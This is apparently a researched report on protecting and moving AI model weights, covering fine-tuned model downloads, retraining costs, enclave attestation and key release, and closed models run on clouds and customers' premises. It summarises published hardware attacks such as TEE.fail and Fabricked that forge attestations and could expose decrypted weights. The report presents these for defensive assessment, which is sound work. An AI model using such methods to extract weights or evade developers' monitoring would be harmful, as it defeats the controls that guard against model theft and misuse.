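Some companies that fine-tune models let customers download the result. Together AI's *Download model* documents a command that downloads a compressed fine-tuned model or a checkpoint (a version saved during training). Nscale's *Download model* describes a single archive containing the weights and settings. Both companies mainly serve open-weight models, so the customer's changes are the only private part.

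The main closed developers do not offer this as a standard service:

- **OpenAI.** In an undated thread on the company's developer forum, *Fine-Tuning Model new prompt to view*, a customer asks how to download a fine-tuned model. The reply is that customers can only call it by name through the API. State of AI adds that OpenAI's standard enterprise terms do not include portability of fine-tuned models, so a customer has to negotiate for it.
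- **Google.** In 2025 its cloud platform customised Gemini models with adapters, which Google stored and ran. Customers used the result through the platform and did not receive Gemini's weights.
- **Anthropic.** The company has offered fine-tuning of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock. Customers could use their version there but could not take it elsewhere.
- **Amazon.** Bedrock also fine-tunes open-weight models. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes how to start and manage the jobs but does not mention downloading the result. A customer who kept the training file could download the same base model and repeat the training elsewhere.

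Amazon's service also accepts these fine-tuning jobs in the format used by OpenAI's software. A customer who has written a program to fine-tune models at OpenAI may be able to redirect it to Amazon with few changes. The customer can't move the fine-tuned model itself, but can reuse much of the work around it.

A contract can improve on these terms. State of AI recommends quarterly escrow deposits of fine-tuned weights if the developer allows them, and otherwise regular exports of data, prompts and test results.

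### Training a replacement

Most customers of closed models will have to fine-tune another model on their own examples. The new model can learn the format, vocabulary and rules that those examples contain. It will not inherit abilities that came from the old base model, and it will make different mistakes.

Suppose that a bank tests both models on 2,000 loan applications and each gets 40 wrong. Their error rates are the same, 2%, but if only ten of the errors are shared, the new model makes 30 mistakes that the bank's staff have never had to deal with. Rare errors are harder to find. If one type occurs once in every 1,000 applications, the chance that a test of 2,000 contains none is

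0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.135, or about 14%.

The training itself may be cheap. If the bank has 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and the supplier trains the model on them three times, the bank pays for 30 million tokens, which cost $300 at an assumed price of $10 per million. If a specialist then spends three minutes checking each of the 2,000 test answers, the checking takes 100 hours and costs $10,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Each further round of training and testing adds to the cost, as does rewriting the prompts and software around the model.

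State of AI estimates, without giving a source, that rebuilding a fine-tuned model takes weeks to months, and notes that the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests planning for 90 to 180 days. The law firm's range is longer than the EU Data Act's standard 30-day switching period. But the Act lets customers extend that period once, for as long as they consider appropriate, and the old supplier must continue the service until the extended period ends. A customer could use the time to run both models on the same cases and compare their answers.

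Retraining a customised model with another supplier depends on having the original examples. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies image models, observes that retraining is often impractical because people lack the computing resources or no longer have the data. A customer can avoid losing the data by storing all training files and their accompanying tests outside the supplier's platform.

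The supplier's terms may also restrict which examples the customer can use. Companies often build training sets from a model's past answers, corrected by staff. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with exceptions for some classification tools and for fine-tuning within OpenAI's own service. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to train competing models. Such clauses mainly target rival developers, and a bank's private loan-review model hardly competes with ChatGPT. But if the bank gives the old model's answers to another developer for fine-tuning, it may need legal advice on whether the result counts as a competing model.

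In the EU, the bank could argue that a ban on using the answers to train a replacement is a contractual obstacle to switching, which the Data Act forbids. The supplier would reply that the Act lets customers move their outputs but does not remove limits on how those outputs are used. The bank can avoid the dispute by recording which examples its staff wrote themselves and training the replacement only on those.

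## Trusted hardware that runs weights without revealing them

A customer that cannot get its own copy of a closed model may still be able to run it in an enclave, which hides the decrypted weights even from the machine's owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes such a design for AI models.

### From measured code to a released key

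Before delivery, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server. Each time the customer's machine starts, it goes through a fixed sequence:

1. The chip measures the program that will run in the enclave by computing a fingerprint of its code.
2. The chip puts the fingerprint into an attestation and signs it. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message that only this enclave can read.
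3. The developer's key server checks that a genuine chip signed the attestation and that the fingerprint belongs to a program the developer has approved.
4. The server encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
6. The enclave runs the model and sends out the answers, but not the weights.

If the customer alters the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes, the server does not release the key, and the customer still has only an encrypted file.

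The signature depends on a private key inside the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into each of its GPUs (the accelerators that run most large models) during manufacture, and no software can read it. The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual requests.

An attestation covers only what was measured. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference, an enclave system from Meta, it found that the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to run hostile code while the attestation still appeared valid, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

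The list of approved programs also has to be kept up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key server still accepts an old enclave program with a known flaw, an attacker could start that program and obtain the weights through it. A customer who wants a fixed version of a model can therefore keep the same weights, but the program that loads them will still need updates.

A cloud company's own key service is convenient, but the company could use it to decrypt the weights, and so could an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account. A key server on the developer's own premises avoids both risks, though it is harder to build well and communicates with the enclave over an outside network. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's study as requiring a key that is generated inside the enclave and never leaves it.

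### Hiding the weights from the customer and the prompts from the developer

The customer can also check the same attestation, then encrypt each prompt so that only the enclave can read it. This setup hides the prompts from the developer and the weights from the customer. A system can also offer just one of these protections. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which hides prompts and responses even from the operator of the machines.

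For this to work, the enclave program must contain no secrets of its own. It is a general loader that accepts any model and prompts it is given. The developer can therefore let the customer's engineers read the source code to confirm that the program does not store prompts, and the developer's own engineers can confirm that it does not send out weights.

Both sides also need to know that the running program matches the source code. If only the developer compiles the code into a program, the customer cannot rule out a hidden addition. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the same source separately and checks that the results are identical.

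*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that this design will become the usual way to use AI online. It gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027. It also points out that the same protections that guard users' queries would guard the weights against theft.

However, complete secrecy would prevent the developer from monitoring misuse, which was Anthropic's reason for retaining customers' Fable 5 data. A developer could put its classifiers inside the enclave, where the fingerprint would cover them and the customer could not switch them off. The classifiers could block a dangerous request, but the developer would learn about it only if the enclave sent a report. The customer would have to agree to the reporting and to what the report contained.

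### Who both sides still have to trust

Enclaves reduce the number of people who can read the weights, but they still require trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, lists AMD, its firmware and whoever physically hosts the machine as trusted. In a cloud, the host usually also runs the software that divides the machine among customers. The security model in the primer therefore treats the same company as trusted not to tamper with the hardware but untrusted as the operator of the software. A complete AI system requires trust in more than these three.

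| Party | What the developer and the customer rely on |
|---|---|
| Processor maker | Sound hardware and firmware, and signing keys that nobody has copied |
| GPU maker | The same for the GPU, and an honest service for checking attestations |
| Host of the machine | No tampering with the running hardware |
| Authors of the enclave program | No hidden functions or serious bugs, including in the libraries they borrow |
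| Operator of the key server | Keys for approved programs only |
| Manufacturers and carriers of parts | No tampering before the machine arrives |

No one on this list guarantees that the service will keep running. The host can always cut the power, and the hardware makers exclude such interruptions from their promises.

The GPU maker's part is especially hard for outsiders to check. NVIDIA publishes some of the software for its H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, but keeps most of the relevant components closed. When Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined the H100 for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), they had to piece the design together from patents, open drivers and messages they intercepted between the software and the chip.

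### What the hardware encrypts

NVIDIA's GPUs can form an enclave only with a processor that can isolate a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's main memory, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also disables debugging tools and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing.

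A large model runs on many GPUs that constantly exchange data. In the mode that gives one customer eight Hopper GPUs, this traffic is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, encrypt it for groups of up to eight. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that NVIDIA's latest system, Vera Rubin, is meant to extend protection to a full rack, with encryption on the fast connections between its processors and GPUs.

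The limit of eight matters for the largest models. The B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes,

which is less than the 1,560 gigabytes of Kimi K3. Eight B300s could hold the model, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for it. An operator with several eight-GPU machines has to protect the traffic between them separately.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU encrypts its own memory, where the weights spend nearly all their time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that Blackwell would do so. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both Hopper and Blackwell hold the weights there unencrypted and rely on access controls to keep other programs out. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes Blackwell the same way. This second account is more convincing because it agrees with NVIDIA's description of the GPU decrypting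 data on arrival, and it explains why computing inside the GPU is hardly any slower in an enclave.

The data in that memory is unencrypted, but it is harder to reach because the memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues think that an attacker who opened the package would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic to memory on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips.

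Some information other than the weights stays visible. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of certain commands but not the data that organises the command queue. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. On the B300, the host still controls the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang note that a customer cannot yet use attestation to verify the software that runs those switches or the routes it sets.

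Cloud companies have adopted the technology quickly. In September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, only Microsoft and Google offered protected H100s for ordinary use. By June 2026, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed eleven providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Amazon uses a different system, Nitro, which it designed to keep its own staff from accessing customers' virtual machines.

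Some designs attach an ordinary GPU to an enclave on the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model by 1% to about 40%, depending mostly on the software. Yin and Wang cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which computing on Hopper GPUs stayed within a few per cent of normal speed. There are now three sets of measurements for Blackwell. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, published one, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), written for Confidential.ai, reports another. Both companies work on confidential computing. NVIDIA published the third set.

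| Measured by | GPU | Loss of output when answering requests |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% with a careful set-up, 30–40% with unsuitable settings or unmodified software |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "98%" of normal performance, but most of the results in its own table are slightly worse than that. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran each main test only once, so their figures are better evidence of a large loss than of its exact size.

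The slowdown arises between the processor and the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its usual speed, but every transfer into or out of the GPU had a fixed set-up time, so programs that make many small transfers slow down the most. Asad and Grunseid simulated a step of text generation with about 181 separate instructions to the GPU, and the enclave made it 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the instructions into one, the step was only 4% slower.

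Operators can therefore recover much of the loss. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, one settings change removed 57% of it. They also cut the loading time of an OpenAI open-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Training is harder to speed up, and Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% with eight GPUs.

To see what this means in money, take the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs, at the assumed rent of about $92,000 a month. A customer who wants the same output despite a 3% loss has to rent slightly more hardware:

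$92,000 ÷ 0.97 ≈ $95,000

With a 27% loss, the rent rises to about $126,000. That is still small compared with the value of a frontier model, so speed is no longer the main objection to enclaves. None of these measurements show whether the protection works.

### Attacks since 2025

In the autumn of 2025, two teams published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its main memory. The processor encrypts everything it sends to that memory, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies a weakness in this encryption that both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit. Until the key changes, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can recognise repetitions and work out secrets from them, and an attacker who can redirect memory traffic can also exploit this regularity.

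Earlier enclaves on personal computers used stronger encryption, but only for a small amount of memory. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), manufacturers gave up some protection when they raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte for servers.

The Hacker News (2025) and KU Leuven, where part of the team works, describe the Battering RAM attack. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the cost of WireTap. SGX, listed in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of main memory.

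| Attack | Affected hardware | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | About $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations, and other secret keys |

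Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for model weights because it defeats the check that controls the release of the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel signing key from a fully updated machine and used it to sign false attestations. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, then ran GPU programs without an enclave. A key server that relied on these attestations would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, which could save the decrypted weights without the attacker having to open a GPU. They demonstrated the attack on a chatbot interface and a programming tool, not on a commercial developer's weights.

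Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked, described in a 2026 USENIX Security paper, lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to protect. It can also forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack succeeded every time.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker watches how a program uses shared parts of the processor, such as its caches, and infers what the program is doing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper that used this approach against TDX. These attacks probably threaten prompts and keys more than weights, because a model reads its weights in much the same way whatever their values are.

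### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work, but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, as the company had already done for WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigations, according to both *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to the Battering RAM team, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail.

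Fixing the flaw requires new chips. The Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can repair it, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues the same about memory encryption in its current processors. The Hacker News reported that Intel advises customers to keep servers in physically secure places and to choose cloud providers that offer independent physical security.

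The companies do fix some problems outside their guarantees. In December 2025 AMD released updates against a different physical attack, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra precaution. Intel recommends that programmers follow its guidance on writing code that resists side-channel attacks. AMD's *SNPeek* describes the techniques in one side-channel study as known and out of scope, but points to new protections in its latest processors.

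In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on main memory, among NVIDIA's goals. But NVIDIA depends on Intel or AMD to protect that memory, and within three months researchers had shown that interposers could defeat both companies' encryption.

### When the customer owns the machine

Excluding physical attacks from the security guarantee is reasonable for a cloud, because the attacker would have to enter a guarded building or bribe someone inside, and the cloud company has a reputation to lose. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer argues that the recent attacks confirm AMD's decision to exclude physical attacks.

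On the customer's own premises, the developer may want to hide the weights from the same person who controls the building. That person can also control the operating system, has years to try, and can buy a second machine to practise on. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the manufacturers' defence, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against", and he is right about weights in a customer's server room.

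RAND requires an enclave that holds weights at SL4 or SL5 to protect against physical attacks, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel and AMD expressly decline to promise such protection, so their enclaves alone cannot bring an on-premises copy to SL4.

Enclaves are still far safer than a readable copy. They prevent a curious administrator, malware on the host or a burglar who takes the drives from reading the weights. The keys in the processor and GPU disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so anyone who unplugs and steals the machine gets only encrypted files. A hospital that has no wish to steal the model, and whose employees lack the skill to do so, becomes a much safer holder.

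Suppose that enclaves cut each holder's annual risk of a leak from 2% to 0.5%. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from about 33% to

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and it leaves out flaws that affect every holder at once. If someone publishes an attack on a chip that all 20 holders use, and only new hardware can fix it, every copy becomes easier to steal at the same time. The developer would then have to stop releasing keys, which would cut off paying customers, or accept the risk until those customers had replaced their machines.

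### Enclosures, guards and remote erasure

After TEE.fail, some enclave operators began to check where machines are located. Chuang and colleagues describe services that confirm a chip is in a secure cloud data centre, and a stricter method in which users approve individual chips. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they guard. A list of approved chips would stop an outsider who had extracted a signing key from some other machine, but not a dishonest customer, whose own chip would be on the list.

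A tamper-resistant enclosure addresses the customer directly. Banks already keep payment keys in hardware security modules, small sealed devices. The best of them surround the circuits with sensors and erase the keys if someone drills or cuts through. A model needs a much larger box. NVIDIA tested B300s with a power limit of 1,100 watts each, so 64 of them would give off up to

64 × 1,100 = 70,400 watts,

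about as much heat as 35 domestic heaters. Cooling pipes, power cables and network cables all have to pass through the enclosure, and each opening is a place to attack. Parts also fail. Every repair means opening the box, which erases the keys, and then proving to the developer that nobody added an interposer before closing it again. Enclosing only the processor and its main memory would be easier and would block the attacks of 2025, but it would leave the GPUs and their connections exposed to other methods.

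Remote erasure costs little to implement, but if it depends on a command, the customer can defeat it by unplugging the network cable before the command arrives. A better version has the enclave delete its key unless the developer's server renews it, for example every 24 hours. This limits how long a customer can keep a disconnected machine running, but it does not stop an attacker who extracts the weights before the key is deleted.

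A lease also takes away much of the independence that on-premises customers want. If the developer fails, the machine stops a day later. Under an order like that of June 2026, the key server would have to refuse renewals to foreign customers. Even without a lease, the machine may need a new key after every restart, so after a power cut it could not run again until the key server issued one. A bank that worries about continuity could ask for a longer lease or a second key server in another country, but either would reduce the developer's control.

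Guards are more effective, because all three interposer attacks require someone to handle the machine. The supplier could post its own staff at the customer's site, with two people present at all times as in the draft standard for SL5. Two people around the clock work

2 × 168 = 336 hours a week,

which takes 8.4 full-time employees, or about ten with holidays and illness. At an assumed cost of $100,000 each, they cost $1 million a year. That is nearly as much as the accelerators, which cost $1.1 million a year at the rent assumed above. A large bank or a defence ministry could afford this, but most hospitals could not.

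The supplier's staff pose a new risk to the customer, because anyone who can attack the machine to obtain the weights can also obtain the prompts. A customer with confidential records therefore won't want to leave the supplier alone with the hardware either. The two could share custody by keeping the hardware in a room that opens only when both are present, with cameras that both can watch.

Another option is a guarded data centre that neither side controls, in the customer's country if the law requires it. Suppliers can also run their own equipment inside a customer's building, as Amazon does with its AI Factories. Of all these measures, keeping the hardware under guard and running the weights in enclaves is the most promising combination, since the guards prevent physical attacks and the enclaves limit what the guards and administrators can see. But it works only for a customer who does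 not need sole possession of the machine.

### Computing on encrypted weights and splitting the model

Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need to trust a chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. A customer could then own the machine and open it without being able to read the weights. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that the method was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

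Secure multi-party computation instead divides each number between several machines. Take a weight of 0.2 and an input of 3, whose product is 0.6. One machine holds 0.7 and another holds −0.5. The two shares add up to 0.2, but each looks random by itself. Each machine multiplies its own share by 3, and the results add up to the right answer:

3 × 0.7 + 3 × (−0.5) = 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6

This is quick if both machines may know the input. If the input is secret too, the machines must exchange messages for every multiplication, and a model performs billions of multiplications for each token. In 2023 Ye Dong and colleagues reported that their system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours. Researchers have since made such systems more efficient, but Kimi K3 has 400 times as many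 weights as LLaMA-7B. The method also fails if the organisations that run the machines secretly combine their shares.

Splitting the model itself is much faster. The customer runs the first few layers on its own premises and sends the intermediate numbers to the developer, which runs the rest. Suppose that each token becomes 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. A prompt of 10,000 tokens then requires the customer to send

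10,000 × 16,384 × 2 ≈ 328,000,000 bytes,

which takes about 2.6 seconds at one gigabit per second. The text itself would be only about 40 kilobytes. Each new token also needs a round trip between the sites. If that takes 30 milliseconds, the model can produce at most 33 tokens a second for one user, even if the computing takes no time.

Those drawbacks are tolerable, but the protection is weak. The customer holds a readable copy of the first layers, and the intermediate numbers can reveal the prompt. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings, which are similar lists of numbers. The customer also cannot run the model alone, because the layers it holds produce no answers without those at the developer's site.

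## Closed models on clouds and customers' premises

Some closed models already run on machines their developers do not own. A developer can put its weights on another company's cloud, or let a supplier run the model on machines in the customer's building. It can also install the model on a network with no outside connection, or deliver the weights to the customer under a licence. These arrangements differ in who can decrypt, stop, update and monitor the model.

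| Arrangement | Who holds the key to the weights | Who can switch the model off | Who can update it | Who can see misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company's systems | The cloud company, or the developer by withdrawing the model | The cloud company, with new versions from the developer | The cloud company, for some models |
| Supplier's machines in the customer's building | Not public | The supplier, or the customer by cutting the power | The supplier | Not public for the most capable models |
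| Disconnected installation | Someone or something on the site | Whoever operates the site | The operator, with files brought in from outside | The customer, and any developer's staff it lets in |
| Delivery under licence | The customer | The customer | The customer, if it installs the new version | The customer |

### Weights on another company's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Claude in two ways. Through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, and AWS handles sign-in and billing. Through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers, AWS runs the model, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Customers get much the same answers from both, but with Bedrock, Anthropic has to trust AWS with its weights.

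AWS built a system called Mantle to run models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, it left out the tools engineers normally use to log in to a server. Mantle accepts only signed updates, and the parts that handle weights and prompts use attestation. Developers have no access to the Bedrock account where their models run.

AWS calls this "zero operator access", mainly as a promise to customers that no employee can read their prompts. But a dishonest administrator who cannot log in to the machine will also find it hard to copy the weights. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* advertises that Mantle protects weights as well as customers' privacy.

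Customers can still lose access to a model on Bedrock when its developer withdraws it. Fable 5 disappeared from the service during the June suspension, and AWS later announced its return with stronger guardrails against misuse. AWS can also suspend a customer that breaks the terms of use or ignores AWS's questions about a suspected violation.

The rules on monitoring have changed since Fable 5's release. With earlier Claude models, prompts and answers had stayed within AWS. At first, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send theirs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS now keeps the data for up to 30 days without sharing it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS does any human review itself, because Anthropic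 makes such a review a condition of access. Customers can still use older models such as Opus 4.8 without AWS keeping their data.

AWS applies a lighter rule to OpenAI's closed models. It keeps only requests that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses them automatically, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Under the same document, these exceptions apply to zero operator access. A Fable 5 customer therefore has a technical barrier against curious administrators, but has agreed that AWS may read some of its prompts.

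### Claude in the customer's data centre

On 2 December 2026 AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres for the first time. They can do so through AWS AI Factories, which AWS had launched a year earlier. The customer supplies the space, power and cooling. AWS installs the accelerators, storage and network, and operates them for that customer alone or for a group it chooses, such as several government agencies.

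AWS states in its FAQ that only its own staff may operate the equipment, although a customer can ask for staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. Installation takes about three to six months once the data centre is ready. AWS sets the price for each customer separately.

The customer's employees use Claude through the same Bedrock interface as in the cloud, but machines on the customer's premises process the prompts and answers. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) says that AWS meets "the security requirements set by Anthropic", which do not appear to be public.

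Amazon names three interested organisations: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian energy company Petrobras and Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers. Forlex explains that many Brazilian law firms need to keep clients' records in their own data centres. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Akbank already uses the system for customer support and risk management, but Amazon writes only that the three are "looking to" bring Claude on premises. Amazon's wording is probably safer, since the product was announced that day.

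Customers can choose from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families. Anthropic's more capable Fable models are available only in some countries. The companies' reasons are not clear, but export law may be one of them. A Turkish bank that uses Claude over the internet sends text to a model that can stay in the United States. If the bank has an AI Factory in Turkey, the weights have to be in Turkey too, even if nobody at the bank can read them.

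AWS offers OpenAI's models in the same way. It lists both developers on its product page and promises that inference runs entirely within the customer's data centre. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that the choice of models will vary by geography. OpenAI had little history with AWS, since its models had been on Bedrock for less than six months, according to OpenAI (2026).

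According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon gives Nitro v7 as one reason why Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises. Nitro v7 is the newest version of the Nitro System, a set of cards and software that AWS builds into its servers to handle networking and storage and to keep virtual machines apart. AWS engineers who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, and AWS says that none of these gives access to customers' data. Amazon announced that Nitro v7 provides zero operator access for NVIDIA's GPUs and for Trainium, its own AI chip.

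Сизов also sees a commercial reason. Companies increasingly use open-weight models because they can run them on their own hardware without trusting an AI laboratory. Through AI Factories, Anthropic can sell to some of those companies without giving them a readable copy of its model weights.

### What the companies have not explained

AWS has published much more about how it protects customers' data than about how it protects the weights from customers. A bank, for example, can keep the keys to its stored data outside AWS, but these are not the keys to Claude's weights. AWS and Anthropic do not appear to have said who holds the keys to the weights, or whether the machines fetch those keys from elsewhere after each restart. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) found no statement about who owns the weights in an AI Factory and no suggestion that a customer may take them away.

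The customer controls the building, so someone there might attach an interposer like those that defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves in 2025. It is unknown whether the same attack would work against Nitro v7. AWS assesses the data centre before it promises a level of service, and its own staff operate the machines. AWS does not explain in these documents whether the customer's workers, such as electricians, may ever be alone with the machines.

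Independent tests would help, but Cornelißen found none of zero operator access in AI Factories. As Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reports, the security company NCC Group reviewed an earlier version of Nitro, and AWS then promised in its service terms that its staff have no technical means of reaching customers' content. That review cannot cover hardware that AWS released later. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes little about security from the launch of Nitro v7, where the main news was the new card's speed of up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the last one.

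AWS engineers have also used mathematical proofs to formally verify the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). One proven property is that no information flows between virtual machines without authorisation, according to slides from a conference on confidential computing (AWS, 2026). This is strong evidence against an attack by software on the same server, but it doesn't cover physical tampering, because the proof concerns the program and assumes that the hardware works as intended.

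An AI Factory also depends on a connection to AWS. Customers manage it through a parent Region, one of AWS's ordinary groups of data centres, although their prompts stay on site unless they choose to link other services. According to Cornelißen, neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running Claude there without any network connection. It is therefore unclear how long, if at all, the model would keep working if the connection were lost.

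An AI Factory probably would not have protected a foreign bank in June either, since both suppliers are American and AWS operates the machines. Cornelißen also raises a question about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Nobody has settled how the law applies to data that AWS says it cannot read. He concludes that the product protects a customer's data from the supplier much better than it protects the customer's ability to continue when the supplier is unwilling or forbidden to serve it.

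### Disconnected installations

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software on machines in the customer's building, and one version is air-gapped, meaning it has no link to Google or the internet. Google made its Gemini models generally available on this version in August 2025, with government agencies in Singapore among the first customers. This version supports confidential computing on both CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Google has announced that the US government authorised it for secret and top secret work.

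A disconnected machine cannot get a key from a remote server after a power cut, so everything needed to decrypt the weights has to be on the site, perhaps inside a sealed security module. An attacker with enough time and skill would have both the encrypted file and the device that can decrypt it. The developer also cannot respond to a newly published attack by withholding keys.

In return, nobody can switch the model off from outside. A foreign government could still order Google to stop supplying updates, spare parts and support, and the installation would slowly become outdated and less secure. Google could also build an expiry date into the software. A customer buying a disconnected model for independence should ask about this before signing, because a failed licence check would stop the model just as a remote command would.

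The operator brings in updates on physical media or through a tightly controlled transfer point. If it does this every 30 days, a fix finished at a random time waits 15 days on average. On a cloud, the same fix could reach every customer within hours. The delay matters most for safety classifiers, since users may share a working jailbreak long before the next update.

American intelligence agencies were early customers for such systems. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for them after 18 months of work. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, which kept secret information out of the weights.

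A developer can still have some role on a classified network. When OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, it described a cloud-only deployment in which it would run its own safety systems, update its classifiers, and involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. OpenAI also ruled out putting the models on edge devices (equipment in the field), where it would have had far less oversight. This is OpenAI's own account of a secret system, so outsiders cannot check how well the oversight works. But the agreement shows that a government may accept a few vetted people from the developer even where it would never accept a connection to the developer's servers.

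Governments also use ordinary connected services with extra restrictions. Fable 5.1 is available on GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for the US government and its contractors. AWS (2026) says that Anthropic's additional rules on data retention, safety review and access apply to this model wherever a customer uses it.

### Weights delivered under licence

Cohere and Mistral go further than Google or AWS by supplying models for customers to run themselves. Cohere offers installation on the customer's premises or in an isolated part of a public cloud. Its *Sovereign AI in Germany* presents control over how a model is deployed, operated and maintained as part of "sovereign AI". Cohere cites a survey it commissioned in which one in three business leaders struggled to explain that term.

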